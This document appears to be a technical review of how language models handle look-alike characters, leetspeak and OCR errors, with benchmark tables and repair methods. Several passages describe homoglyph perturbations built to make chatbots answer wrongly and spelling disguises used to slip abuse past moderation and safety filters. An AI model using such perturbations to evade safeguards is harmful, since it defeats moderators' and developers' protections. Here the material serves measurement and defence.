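Results from tests with deliberate substitutions vary widely. When models had to restore passages full of look-alikes, for example, their scores ranged from 0% to 91%. Most of these tests use Unicode characters. Leetspeak appears mainly in tests of software that detects abusive language.

### Restoring heavily altered passages

One of the ten tasks in SubTokenTest, the benchmark by Hou and colleagues, is "OCR-noise canonicalization". GPT-4.1 helped write the passages, which include harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules). A program then gave each letter a 90% chance of becoming a Unicode confusable (a character that looks similar). The instructions tell the model that the text may contain substitutions such as 0 for o, and ask it to write the original between two answer tags.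 An answer without the tags scores zero.

The table gives the share of passages that each model restored perfectly, the average edit similarity to the original, and the average number of tokens the model produced. The "distilled" models are Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Exact match | Similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.99 | 7,694 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 0.95 | 328 |
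| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.93 | 10,151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 0.92 | 1,366 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 47% | 0.97 | 3,325 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 20% | 0.94 | 619 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 12% | 0.94 | 12,672 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 1% | 0.88 | 3,946 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 0.57 | 12,614 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 0% | 0.17 | 13,376 |

The two measures rank the models differently. At high effort, o4-mini had a higher similarity than GPT-4 but restored far fewer passages perfectly. Since a perfect answer has a similarity of 1, we can work out the average similarity of the imperfect ones:

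(similarity − exact match) / (1 − exact match)

For o4-mini at high effort, this is (0.97 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.94. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 0.73. So o4-mini made small mistakes in many passages, while DeepSeek-V3 restored most passages perfectly but got some badly wrong. Some of DeepSeek-V3's worst scores may come from refusals to write out a harmful request. Refusing 8% of the passages would lower its similarity to 0.92.

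With a character error rate of roughly 70%, copying the altered text unchanged would give a similarity of about 0.3. Qwen-2.5-7B never restored a whole passage, but it scored 0.57, so it corrected some of the errors. The distilled 7B model scored 0.17, which is worse than copying.

The task's name is misleading, because text full of look-alike characters has little in common with OCR output. The published scores cover only substitutions, and the instructions describe the text as an altered prompt and give examples of the substitutions. GPT-5's score of 91% therefore doesn't measure how well it corrects OCR text.

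### What reasoning adds

Hou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps large models with character-level tasks but uses many more tokens. The clearest evidence from the restoration task comes from o4-mini, because the same model ran at two levels of effort. It used roughly 190 reasoning tokens at low effort and 2,500 at high effort, and its exact matches rose from 20% to 47%. The extra effort helped less when o4-mini had to mask phone and card numbers, raising its score from 86% to 88%.

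The other comparisons are less clear. DeepSeek-R1 restored 7 percentage points more of the passages than DeepSeek-V3 but used seven times as many tokens. All the published scores are whole percentages, which suggests there were only about 100 passages, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by 12 points with 23 times as many tokens, but it is also a much newer model, so its lead may not come mainly from reasoning.

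GPT-4 restored 79% of the passages using an average of 328 tokens, little more than the answer itself requires. A large model can therefore undo most of this damage without working through it letter by letter. This fits the evidence from Zhuo and colleagues that models recover much of a damaged text within their layers. Reasoning seems to help mainly with the last few damaged characters, which must also be corrected for a long passage to count as an exact match.

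Small models did not benefit from reasoning. The distilled 32B model restored 1% of the passages, compared with 12% for the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B. Hou and colleagues suggest that small models can't keep track of individual characters well enough, so longer reasoning only adds more errors. Token counts don't reliably measure reasoning here, though. The ordinary Qwen models produced over 12,000 tokens per answer for text that GPT-4 restored in a few hundred, presumably because they sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the limit.

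### Recovering single words

To measure how well models recover a word from its letters alone, Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, gave them single altered words without any context. They took 7,911 English words, nearly all of them common and at least four letters long, and altered them with nine strategies from three classes:

- **Phonetic** strategies keep the sound of the word. ANTHRO Phonetic uses spellings that people have written online, while Zeroé Phonetic and PhoneE generate new ones.
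- **Typo** strategies imitate slips. ANTHRO Typo and Zeroé Typo mostly use misspellings from the internet, and Zeroé Noise adds, deletes and rearranges letters at random.
- **Visual** strategies use look-alikes. Two come from Eger and colleagues' VIPER, which finds them by Unicode description (DCES) or by image (ICES). The third, LEGIT, comes from Seth and colleagues.

For comparison, five people proficient in English restored 500 words each. The paper gives the models' scores as differences from the human scores, and the table converts these differences into the percentage of words recovered. The models saw no worked examples. GNU Aspell is an ordinary spellchecker.

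| | Phonetic | Typo | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 69.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 62.7 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.6 | 54.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 47.8 | 32.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 34.9 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| GNU Aspell | 65.8 | 47.2 | 37.9 |

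The open models had the most trouble with look-alikes. Mistral 7B was 8 points behind people on phonetic spellings but 30 points behind on visual ones, where it did worse than the spellchecker. GPT-4 was the only model to beat people on look-alikes without extra training. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-3.5 at recovering visually altered words, and the tokeniser can't explain that difference because both models use the same one. However, Moffett and Dhingra could use GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 only through services run by the companies that make them, and these services may clean up unusual characters before the model receives the text. If they do, that cleaning accounts for part of the gap between these models and the open ones.

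For both people and models, VIPER's image-based look-alikes caused the most errors, followed by LEGIT's, and those based on Unicode descriptions caused the fewest. The human scores include typing mistakes, so a model could exceed them.

Worked examples helped some models. With 50 examples of visually altered words and their originals, Falcon 40B's score on visual alterations rose from 42.3% to 49.3%. It rose almost as much, to 48.9%, when the examples contained only phonetic spellings and typos. The examples therefore seem to have helped more by clarifying the task than by showing particular substitutions.

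Short words were harder than long ones for every model, probably because fewer letters are left to identify them and more words resemble them. Moffett and Dhingra found a correlation of −0.87 between a model's accuracy and the average length of the words it failed to recover. The words that better models failed on thus tended to be shorter, which suggests that these models have gained more on long words and still struggle with short ones. Moffett and Dhingra instead conclude that larger models gain mostly on short words.

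Familiar non-standard spellings are much easier for models than these mostly artificial ones. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether language models could give the standard form of non-standard spellings. Most models got every one right, and only Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, scored below 90%. Models have probably seen the common variants many times in their training text, next to words that make the meaning clear, but have probably never seen most random combinations of look-alikes.

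### How much context helps

Moffett and Dhingra also tested how much the surrounding text helps. They altered one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers, choosing a word that appears only once. The abstracts date from October 2023, after the release of the models they tested, so the models could not have memorised them. They then asked each model to recover the word both with and without the rest of the abstract. The results for visual alterations, in per cent, were:

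| Model | Recovered alone | Recovered in context | In context, if recovered alone | In context, if not recovered alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 57.2 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.7 | 62.4 | 84.1 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 62.3 | 90.4 | 36.0 |

Context raised the scores by 14 to 17 points. With context, the models recovered a third to a half of the words they had missed without it, but it also made them miss some words they had previously recovered. The results for phonetic spellings and typos were similar.

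Moffett and Dhingra conclude that failure without context strongly predicts failure with it. The figures support this, but they don't show that reading the letters better would close the gap. A rare technical term is hard to recognise from damaged letters and hard to guess from the sentence, so rarity alone may explain why the same words fail in both tests. All three models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

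### Look-alikes in computer science problems

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage students from pasting their homework into chatbots by writing questions that students can read but chatbots answer wrongly.

Alexander and colleagues first tried swapping characters in well-known questions, but this mostly failed to stop chatbots from solving them. ChatGPT and Gemini solved one problem even after the researchers altered nearly every character, which made it hard for people to read. The researchers suspect that the chatbots remembered such problems from textbooks and websites. As evidence, they report that when they deleted the word "rational" from a standard question about "a nonzero rational number", the chatbots put the word back without being asked and proved the familiar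 statement.

The researchers then changed each textbook problem slightly, where necessary, and put a look-alike where it would affect the answer. They used only look-alikes that the chatbots had failed to identify when asked beforehand. In a puzzle about measuring water, they replaced the "8" in "8-gallon jug" with a character that looks like a 6. A person would solve the puzzle for a 6-gallon jug, but Gemini solved it for the usual 8-gallon one.

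Alexander and colleagues report that this method made both ChatGPT and Gemini fail on all 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course. They needed an average of 1.5 attempts per question for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, and altered about three characters per attempt.

These numbers do not show how much look-alikes reduce accuracy on average, because the researchers chose characters that were already known to cause trouble and kept trying until a chatbot failed. The method would count even an unrelated mistake as a success. If a chatbot got a question wrong one time in ten for other reasons, 12 attempts, the most that any question took, would produce at least one wrong answer with a probability of

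1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

Repeated attempts can't explain the whole result, because most questions took only one or two. But the number of altered characters ranged from 0 to 10, so at least one question caused a failure without any look-alikes. To estimate the average effect of look-alikes, researchers would have to choose them at random, give each question the same number of attempts and compare the results with those for the reworded questions in ordinary characters. Alexander and colleagues also judged for themselves whether students could read the characters.

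Replacing more characters with look-alikes did not always do more harm. In a question about the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., the researchers replaced the 1 in every numerator with a character that resembles a 7. ChatGPT treated it as π each time, so it could factor out π and solve the rest normally. When they replaced only the first 1, ChatGPT responded that some symbols had not displayed correctly and solved the textbook version. Zhuo and colleagues' models also performed better with regular noise than with varied noise.

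The experiment is better evidence about memory than about reading. A test made of famous problems will overestimate how well a chatbot reads look-alikes.

### Abusive text in leetspeak

People disguise insults to get them past moderation software, and some alter spelling to try to evade language models' safety filters. A moderation system has to recognise the abuse but doesn't need to restore the exact words, so its task is easier in one respect than SubTokenTest's.

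The standard test is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 short English sentences divided into 29 tests. One of these contains 173 hateful sentences with leetspeak spellings such as "h4te". Five people labelled each candidate sentence, and Röttger and colleagues kept only those that at least four labelled as intended, so the spellings were easy enough for people to understand.

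Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial moderation tools, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) later asked three language models whether each of the sentences was hate speech, usually with a definition in the prompt. In the table, "plain hate" is the average of nine tests of direct hate with normal spelling.

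| System | Tested by | Plain hate detected | Leetspeak hate detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | Röttger and colleagues | 84.6% | 48.0% |
| BERT, second collection | Röttger and colleagues | 73.4% | 43.9% |
| Perspective | Röttger and colleagues | 95.0% | 68.2% |
| SiftNinja | Röttger and colleagues | 8.8% | 16.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Melis and colleagues | 89.3% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Melis and colleagues | 84.3% | 73.0% |
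| Llama-3-8B | Melis and colleagues | 98.9% | 94.1% |

The two BERT models and Perspective scored 27 to 37 percentage points lower on leetspeak than on plain sentences, while the later language models scored only 5 to 12 points lower. SiftNinja missed nearly everything, so its small gain on leetspeak means little. These differences are approximate because the leetspeak sentences are not altered copies of the plain ones.

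Some of the improvement may come from memorization. HateCheck has been public for years, and Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's training data included it. They are certain that Flan-T5's did not, and Flan-T5 still detected 78% of the leetspeak sentences, so memorization can't account for all of the progress.

A model can also score well on this test by flagging too many sentences as hateful. All the leetspeak sentences in HateCheck are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would score 100%. Llama-3 correctly cleared 92% of neutral statements about the groups in the test, but it wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. It also wrongly flagged 62% of the insults aimed at individuals, which HateCheck does not count as hate speech.

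The effect of the prompt's wording confirms that catching hate speech with altered spelling and wrongly flagging harmless sentences are linked. When the prompt's definition listed protected characteristics and added that hate speech can be implicit, Llama-3's error rate on the five tests with altered spelling fell from 5.1% to 2.8%, but its error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech rose from 48% to 67%. A fairer test would add harmless sentences in leetspeak, to show whether a model is responding to the words or only to their unusual spelling.

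An overall HateCheck score is also a poor measure of how well a model handles leetspeak, which appears in less than 5% of the sentences. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 80% and 90% overall in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024), but they could have done so while missing every leetspeak sentence. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has similar tests in ten other languages, with separate spelling changes for Arabic and Mandarin because leetspeak depends on the Latin alphabet.

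Moffett and Dhingra came closer to measuring the effect of spelling alone, because they used the same comments before and after altering them. They altered up to half of the words in 2,830 social media comments, starting with those that most influenced a separate hate-speech detector. Three models then rated how hateful, offensive or toxic each comment was. The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen abusive comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

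| Model | Unaltered | Phonetic, half the words | Typo, half the words | Visual, half the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With look-alikes in half the words, Mistral lost half of its advantage over guessing. Even changing one word in eight lowered its AUC to 0.73. Typos hurt Llama 2 7B more than look-alikes did. The smaller Llama model lost less than the larger one, although it was worse at recovering single words, so word recovery does not fully predict how well a model detects abuse. Some of the losses may be justified, because the researchers kept the original labels and did not check whether people would still find every altered comment abusive.

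In Korean, too, some disguises were harder to classify than look-alikes. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports results for HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, after training on disguised Korean comments. The model misclassified 29% of comments with visual substitutions, 35% of those with altered spacing and syllables, and 36% of those with added symbols and emojis.

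## How to repair the input or strengthen the model

Developers can clean damaged text before the model reads it, or train or design the model to cope with the damage. Cleaning can change correct text, so any test of a repair has to include undamaged text.

### Replacing look-alikes by rule

The simplest repair for Unicode confusables is a table that maps each one to an ordinary letter. A program goes through the text, replaces each Cyrillic а with a Latin a, and deletes invisible characters. This is fast, needs no training and always gives the same result.

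Unicode's confusables file can't serve as this table because it maps some digits to letters. It has also long listed "rn" as the prototype of "m", so a program that replaced every character with its prototype would turn "modern" into "rnodern", adding a typical OCR error to clean text.

Even a better table can damage text in other scripts. The Russian word "сор" (litter) is spelled with three Cyrillic letters that look Latin, so the program would turn it into the English word "cop". In "вода" (water), it would replace the о and the а but leave the other two letters. The word would look the same, but a search would no longer find it. Deleting invisible characters can also do harm, since Persian uses one of them inside ordinary words.

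A safer rule is to replace letters only in words that mix scripts. If "bank" has three Latin letters and a Cyrillic а, the а is probably the substitute. This rule would still wrongly change the physics expression "ρgh", which begins with the Greek letter rho, to "pgh". It would also miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, unless the program checked the script of the neighbouring words.

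Reversing leetspeak takes more steps, because the digits may be real:

1. Select only strings that mix letters with digits or symbols.
2. List every possible reading of each string.
3. Keep the readings that are in a dictionary.
4. If several remain, choose the one that best fits the sentence.

The last step is needed because a 1 can stand for either i or l. The first step protects "150" but also leaves "8111" unrepaired when it stands for "bill". The program could still change "the A1 motorway" to "the AI motorway", so it also needs a list of codes and names to leave alone.

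### The Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, tested a cleaner of this kind, which they called the Adversarial Text Normalizer. It had rules for three types of disguise:

- **Extra characters inside words.** The program splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word doesn't look like a web address, it removes them and joins the letters.
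- **Look-alikes.** The program uses tables to turn unusual Unicode characters back into keyboard characters.
- **Censored words.** The program compares strings such as "k!ll" with a list of offensive terms. The first and last letters and the length have to match.

They ran it on 4,120 hate-speech detection test examples, which they had altered in various ways. The table shows the average score of five detectors, all versions of the language model RoBERTa.

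| Change to the text | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Decorative Unicode fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Spaces inside words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Leetspeak-style swaps | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The cleaner almost completely undid the Unicode changes but did not undo leetspeak substitutions. In the paper's example, "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" comes out unchanged.

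The harm to clean text was small. Across this test and several others, no model's score on unaltered text fell by more than 0.6 points. But all the data was in English, so the tests didn't measure how the tables would affect Russian or Greek text.

Some models already do part of this cleaning. In a test where models had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, invisible characters lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 35.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. BERT stayed at 53.8%, presumably because its tokeniser deletes these characters. The cleaner brought RoBERTa back up to 61.8%.

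Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful text that would get past the detectors, and gave them the cleaner's code halfway through. On the resulting 98 examples, cleaning raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%, largely because many examples used typos and leetspeak-style swaps. Rules can undo only the disguises their writers anticipated. The detectors are several years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but a current system could still use the same rules.

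### Asking a language model to correct the text

A language model can use the rest of the sentence to correct errors that no fixed rule would catch. For example, when OCR misreads "clear" as "dear", a character table cannot restore the word, because every letter in "dear" is ordinary.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their OCR-damaged exam questions. They asked one model to correct each question, then gave the corrected version to Mistral-7B to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that Mistral got right.

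| WER of the questions | Uncorrected | Corrected by ChatGPT-3.5 | Corrected by Mistral-7B | Corrected by Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 50.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| 5.4% | 47.2 | 50.3 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| 14.9% | 46.8 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| 24.7% | 43.9 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 44.2 |
| 35.0% | 45.3 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 42.0 |

ChatGPT-3.5's corrections raised Mistral's accuracy by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points on the damaged questions without lowering it on the clean ones. On clean questions, Mistral's own corrections lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, and Llama-2's lowered it by 5.3. Llama-2 sometimes invented text or left some out. For example, it returned the introductory sentence of a question about Darwin without the question itself.

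After Mistral's own corrections, its accuracy was between 46.6% and 47.7% whether the questions were clean or damaged. It therefore seems to have repaired much of the damage while adding about the same number of new errors every time. On damaged questions, the average gain was 1.4 points. At these rates, correcting a whole collection would pay off only if nearly three-quarters of the questions were damaged:

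3.8 / (3.8 + 1.4) ≈ 73%

ChatGPT-3.5 was also more capable than Mistral, so anyone who could send it a question to correct could have asked it for the answer instead. A strong corrector makes more sense when a collection needs cleaning only once and a cheaper model will then use it many times.

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a small corrector with 1.1 billion parameters, but it failed to recover the meaning of the damaged questions. Shim and colleagues had more success with a model of about the same size. They trained it on 30,000 Wikipedia passages with simulated errors, including mixed-up columns, and used it to correct OCR text before searching two document collections. They measured recall as the share of questions for which the right document was among the top one, three or five results.

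On VisualMRC, a collection of web pages, average recall rose from 65.8% to 66.7%. On DUDE, a more varied set of documents, the reported average rose from 25.3% to 29.8%, a relative gain of 17.3%. But the individual scores in the table average only 28.7%, which would make the relative gain about 13%. More than half of that smaller gain came from one of the four search models, whose recall rose from 19.2% to 26.7%. The other three gained between 1 and 3 points.

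Shim and colleagues trained six more correctors, each on a single type of error. On DUDE, the one trained only on column errors beat the general corrector, which the researchers attribute to the regular columns in these documents. On VisualMRC, the deletion-only and insertion-only correctors did slightly worse than no correction. The researchers suspect these two looked for their own type of error even where there was none.

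The gains in question answering were small. On receipts, F1 rose from 36.7% to 37.2% for one language model and from 44.8% to 45.0% for another. Yet when GPT-4o-mini compared the original and corrected text of 100 documents from each collection, it chose the corrected version for 94 of the VisualMRC documents and 86 of the DUDE ones. Its instructions were to judge qualities such as coherence and clarity, and a receipt can have both even when its total is wrong.

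Gómez Rey and colleagues got much worse results in their comparison of thirteen ways to extract text from Spanish PDFs. They gave the text to Qwen3-8B one paragraph at a time and told it to correct OCR errors without changing or inventing content. The table shows the accuracy of the text before and after correction. Character accuracy is 100% minus the CER, and word accuracy is 100% minus the WER. PyMuPDF and the first version of Docling copy the PDF's text layer, so their figures exclude documents without one. Marker reads the page image with its own vision models.

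| Extraction method | Character accuracy, before | Character accuracy, after | Word accuracy, before | Word accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF | 84.1% | 56.0% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Docling, text layer | 83.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 85.4% | 74.6% | 78.1% | 67.4% |
| Docling with Tesseract | 89.1% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Marker | 98.7% | 82.8% | 97.7% | 79.3% |

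Qwen's corrections made the text from all five methods worse. The largest loss was on clean scans, where Marker's character accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7%. Qwen probably left out or added long passages in at least one of the three documents in this average, because a few wrongly changed words couldn't lower accuracy that much.

Correction produced a few small improvements. On pages with several columns, it raised the word accuracy of the EasyOCR text from 69.5% to 72.3%, though character accuracy fell. The study tested only one fairly small model with one prompt, so a stronger model might do better. Gómez Rey and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which the benefit of correction depended on the language and the initial quality of the OCR text.

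### Why overcorrection is hard to notice

Overcorrection means changing text that was already right. In the Spanish documents, Qwen replaced the correct Latin word "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores". It also failed to correct "vándulos", a misreading of "vándalos" (Vandals). Anyone who knows Spanish will see that "vándulos" is wrong, but they will have no reason to suspect "poseedores" unless they check the original page.

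Correction is more likely to do harm when the OCR text is good. Suppose that a corrector repairs a share r of the wrong words and spoils a share h of the right ones. If e is the word error rate, correction reduces the number of errors only if

r × e > h × (1 − e), or e > h / (r + h)

If a corrector repairs 70% of wrong words (r) and spoils 1% of correct ones (h), it breaks even at a word error rate (WER) of 1.4%. In a 1,000-word text with a WER of 10%, it would repair 70 of the 100 wrong words and spoil 9 others, leaving 39 errors. With a WER of 1%, it would repair 7 of the 10 wrong words and spoil about 10 others, leaving 13.

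Even when there are fewer errors, the remaining ones may be worse. If the 100 original errors were mostly strings like "vándulos", a reader could find them with a spellchecker, but the 9 new ones are likely to be real words that fit the sentence.

The most important precaution is to keep the original OCR text so that a program can list every change. It can then reject corrections that alter a digit or a name, or that make a paragraph much shorter or longer. A length check would have caught Llama-2's missing question. Gómez Rey and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which restricting a model to valid words reduced invented text, but that restriction would not have prevented "poseedores". They recommend trying any corrector on a representative sample first.

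Another option is to correct only text that seems wrong. In *DOCOCR-EVAL*, Xu and colleagues have a vision-language model check each block of OCR text for misread characters, wrong word boundaries and content that doesn't fit the rest of the page. The model corrects the first two problems from the text alone. If the content doesn't fit, it rereads that part of the page image. On one form, PaddleOCR had produced "ACCEPTANCE-ANTRO", and rereading the image gave the correct "ACCEPTANCE/INTRO".

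The best combination of checks varied. Rereading the image worked best for Chinese exam papers, while correcting from the text alone worked best for French prescriptions, which are full of medical abbreviations. The study measured how well these corrections help to rank OCR tools, not whether the corrected text was more accurate. It found correction slow and sometimes expensive, and recommends it as an option, not a default. Such checks are also likely to miss an error such as £1,800 for £1,300, because the wrong figure looks plausible.

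### Training on damaged text

Developers can train the model on a mixture of clean and damaged text instead of repairing the input. Namysl and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on programs that find names of people, places and organisations. Both methods start with a clean sentence x, its correct labels y and a damaged copy x̃.

In data augmentation, the program learns to label both versions correctly:

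L_augm = L₀(x, y) + α L₀(x̃, y)

L₀ is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the program gives the correct labels a low probability. Training adjusts the program to lower the total loss, and α sets how much the damaged copy counts toward that total. The program learns to label both "Jerusalem" and "lerusalem" as places.

In stability training, the program learns the correct labels only from the clean sentence. A separate term penalises it for making a different prediction when the sentence is damaged:

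L_stabil = L₀(x, y) + α Σ D(clean prediction, damaged prediction)

The sum runs over the words in the sentence. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that the program gives "Jerusalem" a 90% chance of being a place and a 10% chance of being an organisation, but gives "lerusalem" 60% and 40%. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

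If the two predictions were the same, D would be zero.

Namysl and colleagues randomly damaged about 10% of the characters in the training text, then tested the programs on errors drawn from their Tesseract confusion matrix. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for four of the eight combinations of program and test set. FLAIR, BERT and ELMo are language models that give the programs information about each word.

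| Program | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: augmentation | Clean: stability | OCR errors: ordinary training | OCR errors: augmentation | OCR errors: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, English | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| BERT, English | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| ELMo, English | 92.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| FLAIR, German (GermEval) | 85.1 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 70.2 |

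Across all eight combinations, data augmentation raised F1 on text with OCR errors by 8 to 13 points, and stability training by 8 to 12 points. Scores on clean text rose or fell by at most 0.6 points. Augmentation recovered only 37% to 58% of the accuracy lost to OCR errors. Running a spellchecker on the text first did not help, and it lowered accuracy on clean text.

The training errors didn't have to be realistic. Programs trained on errors from the Tesseract matrix did at most slightly better than those trained on random ones. The best results came from damaging 10% to 30% of the characters. But the test errors were also simulated, one character at a time, so the results may not carry over to joined words or mixed-up columns.

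### Combining several kinds of simulated damage

Xu and colleagues tested their training method on real OCR output, using their photographs of handwritten Chinese sentences. They damaged the training sentences in three ways:

- They replaced characters or words according to a confusion matrix.
- They ran the sentences through their trained error generator.
- They blanked out each word in turn to find the ones that most affected the classifier's answer, then replaced those with something that OCR software confuses with them.

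This gave them far more damaged sentences than they could use efficiently, and many were too easy to teach the classifier much. They therefore selected the hard ones during training:

1. Train the classifier on clean sentences.
2. Make many damaged copies of each sentence.
3. Compare the classifier's internal representation of each damaged copy with that of the clean original.
4. Keep the pairs that differ most.
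5. Train on these pairs and the clean sentences, then select new pairs for the next round.

The training loss is similar to the one in stability training:

L = α L_stand + (1 − α) L_sim

L_stand is the ordinary loss. L_sim is the cosine distance between the outputs for the clean and damaged sentences, which is zero when the outputs point in the same direction. The table shows F1 scores (%) for a Chinese version of BERT. "Simple mixture" means training on all three kinds of damage without selecting hard examples or using the stability loss.

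| Task | Training | Clean text | OCR, 3.42% errors | OCR, 6.11% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Clean text only | 86.4 | 84.9 | 83.8 |
| | Simple mixture | 87.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| | Full method | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.1 |
| Personification | Clean text only | 84.1 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| | Simple mixture | 84.3 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| | Full method | 85.7 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| Parallelism | Clean text only | 73.5 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
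| | Simple mixture | 75.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| | Full method | 76.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

The full method improved every score, including those on clean text. But the test sets contain few positive examples, and only 48 sentences use parallelism. On the text with 6.11% errors, the classifier found 29 of them after training on clean text, 32 with the simple mixture and 35 with the full method. Selecting hard examples and adding the stability loss therefore helped it find only three more sentences. The consistent gains across tasks are better evidence than any single score.

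In Xu and colleagues' table, training with random edits slightly lowered F1 on personification, from 84.1% to 83.7% on clean text and from 78.7% to 78.1% on text from the more accurate OCR engine. This contradicts their statement that every type of training on damaged text improved every score.

Training on damaged text works only if the damage leaves the correct answer unchanged. It usually does in tasks such as spotting metaphors. In question answering, however, a simulator might turn £1,300 into £1,800 while the answer key still lists £1,300. The model would then learn to give answers that the text doesn't support. It is safer to leave names and numbers intact, or to update the answer key to match.

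These studies trained fairly small, specialised classifiers, so it is unclear how much the same training would help a large general-purpose model. Most users of commercial models also cannot retrain them this way and can only change the input.

### Models that read bytes or pictures of text

Some models read text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store it, so they don't need a tokeniser. Each English letter takes one byte, so "modern" has six bytes and "rnodern" has seven, and the last five are the same in both. An ordinary tokeniser might split the two words into completely different tokens, which hides how similar they are.

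Bytes contain no information about what a character looks like. A Latin a is the single byte 97, while a Cyrillic а is the pair 208 and 176. A byte-level model would have to learn from its training text that the two look alike, just as an ordinary model does.

The main drawback of working with bytes is that the input becomes longer. The 613-character English passage that GPT-4o's tokeniser split into 128 tokens would take at least 613 bytes, or 4.8 times as many units. Because a standard model compares each unit with all the earlier ones, it would make about 23 times as many comparisons. The Byte Latent Transformer, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length and running the largest part of the model once per patch instead of once per byte.

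The results from Namysl and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that smaller units help. With ordinary training, OCR errors lowered English F1 by 15.6 points for FLAIR, which reads individual characters, and by 22.7 points for BERT, which reads tokens. The two models also differ in other ways, and the FLAIR program used an additional set of word vectors, so the smaller units may account for only part of this gap.

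Large models may benefit less, since fragmentation alone did them little harm in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues. A byte-level model still has to deal with wrong and missing letters.

Other models read rendered text, which a program draws as a picture and the model reads in pieces. In most fonts, a Latin a and a Cyrillic а give these models exactly the same input, and many invisible characters disappear. The 4 in "M4T3R14L" also looks a little like an A, as it does to a person.

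Such a model could also make the same mistakes as people, such as reading "rnicrosoft.com" as "microsoft.com" or confusing a 1 with an l in a product code. Its results could depend on the font. Drawing the text again can't undo an OCR error that turned "clear" into "dear", because the new picture clearly shows "dear".

### Going back to the page image

If the scan still exists, reading it again with a better recogniser may work better than correcting the old text. In the comparison by Gómez Rey and colleagues, Marker's character accuracy was above 97% for every type of document. On scans without a text layer, it reached 99.7%, compared with 77.2% for Docling with Tesseract. Rereading the scan is also the most direct way to recover a misread amount, since the scan shows whether the amount is £1,300 or £1,800.

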